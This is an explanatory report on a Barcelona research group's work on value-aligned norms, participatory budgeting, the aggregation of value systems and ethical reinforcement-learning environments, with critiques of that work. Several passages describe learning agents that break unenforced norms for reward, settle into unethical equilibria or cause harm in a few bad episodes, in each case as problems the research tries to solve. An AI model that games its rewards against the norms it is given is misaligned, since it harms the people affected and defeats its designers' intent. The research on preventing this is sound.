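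The thesis illustrates the methods with cases about public civility, border control and healthcare, and its experiments measure how long the software takes to solve generated problems. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), Serramia Amoros and co-authors also applied the numerical method to the European Values Study, a large survey of what Europeans believe. None of these tests shows whether people would prefer to live under the norms the software selects.

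### Participatory budgets in Barcelona and Warsaw

The method can choose among public projects as well as norms. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Barcelona runs the process on Decidim, an online platform for citizen participation. The city council helped fund Serramia Amoros's doctoral research through a project on AI for the platform. López Sánchez presented the idea to Decidim's community in a short talk, *Towards ethical participatory budgeting*.

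In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (2023), Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues used data from Barcelona's 2020–2023 round, in which about 40,000 people took part and the ten districts shared 30 million euros. The city had funded projects in order of votes, skipping any that cost more than the remaining budget.

To add values to the votes, the researchers inferred what the city's government cared about from municipal spending, assuming that a government spends most on what it values most. Social welfare got a weight of 0.195, equality 0.190, security 0.181 and ecology 0.119. A project's alignment was the sum of the weights of the values in its official categories, so a plan to renew greenery and a children's area scored 0.119 + 0.190 = 0.309 for ecology and equality.

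Spending is a poor guide to values where a city has limited powers. Healthcare got the lowest weight, 0.012, but regional governments run most of Spain's health service, so Barcelona could value health highly and still spend little on it.

The researchers then computed every selection of projects for which neither the votes nor the alignment could rise without the other falling. They picked the selection with the highest product of votes and alignment. This rule, the Nash rule from bargaining theory, treats the citizens and the government as two parties negotiating. A second bargaining rule usually gave the same result in Barcelona.

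The district of Sants, which had 3.6 million euros to spend, shows what changed:

| Selection in Sants | Projects | Share of highest possible votes | Share of highest possible alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by the city | 5 | 60.4% | 24% |
| Highest total votes | 11 | 100% | 86.6% |
| Votes and values (Nash rule) | 11 | 98.2% | 90.5% |

Taking values into account changed only one of the eleven projects. A pedestrianisation scheme, which the city had categorised under social welfare, replaced a "superblock" scheme in the ecology category. Most of the difference from the city's own selection came from using the budget more efficiently. The city had spent much of it on a few expensive projects, including 1.6 million euros on a sports ground that came second in the vote, with 2,890 supporters. Both computed selections left out the sports ground and funded several cheaper projects instead.

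Across Barcelona's ten districts, the Nash rule kept 98.3% of the highest possible votes on average and reached 96.6% of the highest possible alignment. On average, about 92% of its projects were also in the selection that maximised votes. The results for Warsaw's 2021 budget were similar, at 97.3% and 96.5%, with an overlap of 94%.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a government can include its values without compromising the will of the people. The figures support this for these two cities, but the scoring made agreement between votes and values likely. In Barcelona, a project could promote a value but never demote one, so funding more projects tended to raise both the vote total and the value total. For example, a pedestrianisation scheme lost no points for making life harder for drivers. If projects could score negatively, votes and values might conflict more.

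The researchers argue that the government's values should count in a vote meant for citizens because citizens elected the government and because turnout in participatory budgets is low, normally between 1% and 15% of voters. Including the government's values gives some indirect weight to people who did not take part. The researchers also hope that governments will put more money into the process if the results fit their aims, though they have not tested this.

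### Combining value systems that differ

A government's spending gives a single value system, but the people it governs disagree about values. Roger Lera-Leri, a doctoral student at IIIA, worked with Rodríguez-Aguilar, López-Sánchez and others on how to combine many value systems into one. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the consensus *x* that is closest to everyone's positions *x*ᵢ, by minimising

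(Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the influence of person *i*, and *p* ranges from 1 to infinity and sets how much large disagreements count. At *p* = 1, the method minimises total disagreement, which favours the majority. As *p* grows, the people furthest away count for more, and at infinity only the largest distance counts. The researchers call the first extreme utilitarian and the second egalitarian.

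Suppose three people with equal influence give safety weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| *p* | Consensus | Distance from the first two people | Distance from the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At *p* = 1 the third person has no effect on the result. The researchers prove that at *p* = 2 the consensus is the ordinary average. At *p* = ∞ it lies halfway between the extremes, and would stay there if a thousand more people chose 0.1. People can also gain by exaggerating in this case. The third person could move the consensus to 0.55 by claiming a weight of 1 instead of 0.9.

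The method combines how people interpret values and how they rank them. Two people may both value respect but disagree about whether wearing black to a funeral shows it. The method therefore computes a consensus on how far each action promotes each value, then a consensus on which values matter more.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, tried this on 34 countries in the European Values Study, using the values religiosity and permissiveness. They measured a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its people who consider religion important, so a figure above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness. With countries weighted by population, the consensus rose from 0.444 at *p* = 1 to 0.580 at *p* = ∞, and religiosity overtook permissiveness between *p* = 2 (0.495) and *p* = 3 (0.521).

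At infinity, the consensus is exactly halfway between the highest preference for religiosity, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. The opinions and populations of the other 32 countries make no difference. The researchers present the example as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about European values.

The 2024 paper adds a more practical case, a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices. The researchers used the points and explanations to estimate how each of 795 participants ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

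At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place. From *p* = 2 to *p* = 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. At infinity, all five values tied. Moving from *p* = 1 to infinity reduced the largest gap between a participant's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, and increased the average gap by about 8%. That increase seems small for the protection it gives the minority, but a five-way tie doesn't help a municipality decide what to do.

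The choice of *p* can therefore change the result or make it uninformative. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave this choice to the decision-maker, who measures how far the consensus for each *p* lies from the two extremes. The two distances were about equal near *p* = 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European case. The decision-maker can then weigh how much average disagreement to accept to bring the consensus closer to the people furthest from it. This makes the choice easier to understand and to defend in public, but it doesn't determine which *p* is fair. The researchers also plan to let each person choose their own *p*, which would require another rule for combining those choices.

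Rodríguez-Aguilar and his colleagues propose estimating people's values, and how they rank them, from surveys and from people's own explanations, perhaps with software that detects values in text. In the Dutch consultation, the five values came from the reasons residents gave, although researchers still decided which reasons expressed which value. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) adds that the right way to combine value systems depends on the problem, so a method that suits a municipal budget may not suit other decisions.

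## Environments that lead learning agents to act ethically

An agent will not necessarily obey norms, even when the norms were chosen for the values they serve. An electronic institution can block a forbidden message, but an agent that learns by trial and error will break any norm that isn't enforced this way whenever doing so earns it more reward. Manel Rodríguez-Soto worked on this problem in his doctoral thesis under Rodríguez-Aguilar, *Reinforcement learning for value alignment* (2023), which won an award from the University of Barcelona.

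The team changes the rewards an agent learns from rather than the agent itself. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In an ethical environment, the designer sets the rewards so that the agent's best policy is also ethical.

### Turning a moral value into rewards

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a moral value as a set of norms and a score for each action, from −1 if it strongly demotes the value to 1 if it strongly promotes it. The norms and scores have to agree, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory action must have a score of zero or higher.

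The researchers use both norms and scores because some actions, such as giving to charity, are good without being a duty. Norms alone would leave out these actions, which philosophers call supererogatory, and scores alone would not distinguish them from duties.

Each part becomes a reward:

- *R*ₙ is −1 for every norm the agent violates, and 0 if it violates none.
- *R*ₑ is the action's score if the score is positive, and 0 otherwise.

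The agent therefore receives no penalty for an action that is bad but permitted. The researchers chose this to avoid restricting the agent more than the norms do.

The agent also has its own reward, *R*₀, for the job its owner wants done. Multi-objective reinforcement learning handles problems like this, in which an agent receives a separate reward for each objective. Most learning algorithms need a single number, so the designer combines the rewards:

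*R*₀ + *w*(*R*ₙ + *R*ₑ)

The number *w* is the ethical weight. A policy counts as ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much of *R*ₑ as possible. The team looks for the smallest weight at which every optimal policy is ethical and does the agent's own job as well as any ethical policy can. A small weight keeps the environment close to the original.

### The public civility game

In the team's standard example, two agents are on their way to work when the one on the left finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which hurts the other agent if it is standing there, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still at the start.

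The learning agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step before that. Civility's only norm prohibits hitting the other agent with garbage. The learning agent receives 1 for using the bin, and it may throw the garbage aside if it hits nobody.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.7. Under the unethical policy, which throws the garbage without regard to the other agent, the agent arrives after three steps and its own reward is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67. Under the ethical policy, which always uses the bin, it arrives after five steps and gets only 0.59. A third policy, which the researchers call "regimented", obeys the norm but does no more good than it has to. Judging by its score, it uses the bin about half the time.

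| Policy | Own reward | Ethical reward | Total at *w* = 1 | Total at *w* = 6 | Total at *w* = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 4.17 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

With a weight below about 5.2, the unethical policy pays best. Between 5.2 and 7, the agent does best by obeying the norm and otherwise suiting itself. The ethical policy catches up with the regimented one when

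0.59 + 0.24*w* = 1.43 + 0.12*w*

which gives *w* = 7. At exactly 7 the two policies tie, so the designer needs a slightly larger weight, such as 7.1.

In general, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one positive weight. It then takes the two policies in this set that have the highest ethical rewards and, as in the equation above, finds the weight at which the first overtakes the second in every state.

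To check the result, the researchers trained an agent with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. With a weight of 7.1, the agent learned to take the garbage to the bin. Its rewards settled at 0.59 and 0.24, matching those of the ethical policy, in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The smallest weight leaves little room for error, though. At 7.1, the ethical policy scores only about 0.01 higher than the regimented one, so an agent that learned slightly imperfectly could easily end up with the regimented policy. The necessary weight also scales with the agent's own rewards, so multiplying them all by ten would raise it from 7 to 70.

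### What the guarantee requires

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, a large enough weight on the ethical reward always exists. Every unethical policy earns less ethical reward than an ethical one, so raising the weight eventually makes it the worse choice, however well it does at the agent's own job. A finite environment has a finite number of policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so the designer can choose a weight large enough to make every unethical one worse than an ethical policy.

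The proof therefore needs a finite environment. It also needs an ethical policy to exist, and some environments have none. Suppose a robot can do two good deeds, worth 1 each, only by violating one norm. Violating it brings an ethical reward of 2 − 1 = 1, while obeying it brings 0. No policy both obeys the norm and does the most good, so none counts as ethical, and a larger weight on the ethical reward only increases the robot's incentive to break the norm.

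The researchers also exclude norms that contradict each other. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true moral dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that decides it wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This seems reasonable for rare dilemmas, but conflicts between values such as safety and mobility are common, and one side often has stronger arguments.

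Finally, the agent has to find the optimal policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to find it in a small environment if the agent trains for long enough. The guarantee covers only the policy learned by the end of training, and the agent may hit the other agent many times before then, so this training should take place in a simulator.

None of these conditions requires the value to be the right one. The 2022 paper deals only with how to instil a morality in a machine, not with which morality to choose. If the designer of the civility game had forgotten to prohibit hitting people, the method would still have produced a weight and an agent that was "ethical" by the definition.

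### Several values in order

Most decisions involve more than one value, and the 2022 paper suggested Serramia's work on ranked values as a way to handle this. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a value system. Its algorithm adds linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

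The agent first does as well as it can on the highest-ranked value, and uses lower values only to choose between policies that are equal on everything above them. Suppose two ways of driving are equally safe, but the first scores 4 for achievement and 5 for comfort, while the second scores 5 for achievement and 3 for comfort. An agent that ranks achievement above comfort picks the second, and one that ranks comfort higher picks the first.

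The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement stood for the vehicle's own objective. The vehicle learned to follow the values, and its behaviour changed when their order changed. The researchers also used an artificial environment to measure how much computation the guarantee requires as the number of values increases.

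A guarantee about optimal policies is useful only if an optimal policy exists. Suppose a designer rewards an agent only if its policy keeps the chance of an accident below 1%. If more risk brings more reward, the agent can always do better by moving a little closer to 1%, so no policy is optimal.

*An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodríguez-Soto, Rodríguez-Aguilar and López-Sánchez, 2024) studies this problem in general. A utility function combines several objectives into one number that expresses a user's preferences. Researchers routinely used such functions without knowing which of them have an optimal policy, or which preferences they can express. The paper identifies families of preferences and utility functions for which an optimal policy always exists. Rodríguez-Soto has since continued this theoretical work alone in *Optimising Utility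 Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### Several agents and larger environments

The exact method does not scale well. It assumes that agents can see the whole state of their environment and that they learn perfectly, and computing the convex hull requires solving the learning problem for many weights. Arnau Mayoral-Macau, a doctoral student of Rodríguez-Aguilar and Rodríguez-Soto, is developing versions that need less computation.

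Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, work with several agents at once. No policy is best for an agent regardless of what the others do, so the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the agents with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first. The result serves as a model of ethical behaviour.
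2. Search for a weight that leads ordinary agents to behave like the model. The search repeatedly narrows the range of possible weights, training new agents each time.
3. Build the final environment, in which agents receive only the combined reward.

Agents in the final environment cannot tell the ethical part of the reward from the rest, so they cannot decide to ignore it. The researchers want this because other people may train agents there, with algorithms and priorities unknown to the designer. The approach works only if those people train their agents on the designer's rewards.

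The team tested the method on the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples. In an earlier, smaller version, agents with unequal abilities needed apples to survive and could give to a shared donation box or take from it. The new version has more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the exact method. In the resulting environments, agents learned to act with beneficence, so the whole population survived. The experiments also showed that agents may fail to learn their own tasks if the weight is too large.

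This is a much harder test than the civility game, but the agents are no longer guaranteed to learn ethical behaviour. They use neural networks, which often find good equilibria in practice but are not proven to do so. The definition of the final environment also requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical, so there may be unethical ones that the agents could settle into instead.

### Safety in a driving simulator

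The search for the weight took about 86% of the approximate method's computation in the original experiments. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this search by using a learning algorithm that adjusts the importance of safety during training. The algorithm raises it when the agent does worse on safety than it recently did and lowers it otherwise. They then use the settings at the end of training as the weights.

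They tried this in MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which the agent controls acceleration and steering. The car's own reward depends on its speed, its progress and how soon it arrives. Its safety reward at each step has three parts:

- up to 0.125 for staying in the centre of the lane
- up to 0.5 for driving in the rightmost lane
- a penalty of up to 0.7 for driving below 20 km/h

A collision or leaving the road ends the episode with a penalty of 2,000.

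The penalty for driving below the minimum speed shows why the rewards must be written carefully. Without it, a car parked perfectly in the right-hand lane would collect 0.625 at every step, and an agent that puts safety first might never drive. With it, the parked car gets 0.625 − 0.7 = −0.075.

The researchers report that the method works for this kind of continuous control, which earlier versions had not attempted. They designed tests of whether repeated runs produce similar weights, whether new agents trained with those weights drive safely, and whether weights from one road work on another. They call the paper work in progress. They also removed all random events from the simulator, so the results do not show how the cars would handle unpredictable traffic. The shortcut also lacks a proof. The settings changed throughout training, and the final ones may not be enough for an agent that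 learns from scratch.

### Objections

The best-supported criticism is that an agent can appear ethical on average and still behave terribly in a few episodes, and good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. For this reason, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) contrast their own approach with the team's linear weighting in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One agent stopped receiving rewards for progress once it had killed more than one animal in an episode. Others learned from a weighted sum of the game's reward and a penalty for killing.

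The first agent scored 34.2 in the game and killed more than one animal in 0.4% of episodes. The weighted agent with the closest score, 35.3, did so in 13.8%. In the worst tenth of episodes, the first agent killed 1.04 animals on average and the weighted agent killed 2.20.

This is good evidence against choosing a moderate weight and trusting the average, but weaker evidence about the ethical weight. The weighted agent in the comparison used 0.1, the lowest of the five weights that Singh and colleagues tried by hand. The highest weights almost eliminated killing and lowered the score about as much as the other methods did. Under the team's definition, an ethical policy has no violations. Since *R*ₙ is never positive, a good episode cannot cancel out a bad one, so an average of zero means no violations in any episode.

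The criticism does apply when some violations are unavoidable, because then no weight meets the definition. It also applies to the approximate methods, whose agents may come close to the optimum on average and still have a few bad episodes. The team's tests would be more useful if they reported the worst episodes as well as the average.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object to the fixed ranking of values. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than another person's welfare. A fixed ranking cannot express this. The 2022 paper lets the score of an action depend on the circumstances, so a designer could build some exceptions into the scores, but the ranking would stay the same.

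Knoks and Slavkovik also question whether achievement is a moral value at all, since it stands for the agent's own objective. If it ranks above a real moral value, the agent will sometimes put its own interests ahead of morality. This seems harmless in a car that ranks achievement above comfort. It would be more worrying if achievement ranked above fairness or privacy, and the method lets a designer rank it that way. They nevertheless prefer the approach to two others they examine, because its separate rewards for different values resemble the separate reasons people have for acting.

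A third objection is that rewards cannot give an agent reasons. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, proposes an agent that learns rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" from a human judge's corrections, and then acts on the duties it derives. Such an agent could explain that it abandoned a delivery because someone was in the water, and the same rule would apply on a different river. An ethical weight is specific to one environment, and an agent trained with it can explain an action only by saying that it brought the most reward. Dargasz compared a prototype with ethical environments in simulated bridge crossings and found the results promising, but also identified shortcomings in the prototype. Her agent depends on its judge much as an ethical environment depends on its designer.

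Independent tests of the team's method are scarce. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the field in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and found that research groups seldom share test problems and usually compare their ethical agents with agents that have no ethics. All the papers they found on the civility game came from Rodríguez-Soto's team. An agent that uses the bin shows that the mathematics works, but comparing the method with its rivals on problems chosen by others would give better evidence of whether it is superior.

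### VALAWAI and generative AI

Rodríguez-Aguilar contributes to VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence), a 3.9-million-euro project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme that aims to build human values into autonomous systems. He also leads EMOROBCARE, a 906,000-euro Spanish project on emotional robots for care.

Antonio Lobo, one of Rodríguez-Aguilar's current master's students, is working on the value alignment of generative AI. Lobo, López-Sánchez, Serramia and Chengheng Li Chen have also written a workshop paper, without Rodríguez-Aguilar, on the ethical, legal and psychological self-criticism of AI systems. Ethical environments would be hard to apply directly to a language model, because the designer would need norms and scores for open-ended text instead of a short list of actions.

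On his website, Rodríguez-Aguilar lists no interviews, talks or signed statements about AI safety or governance.
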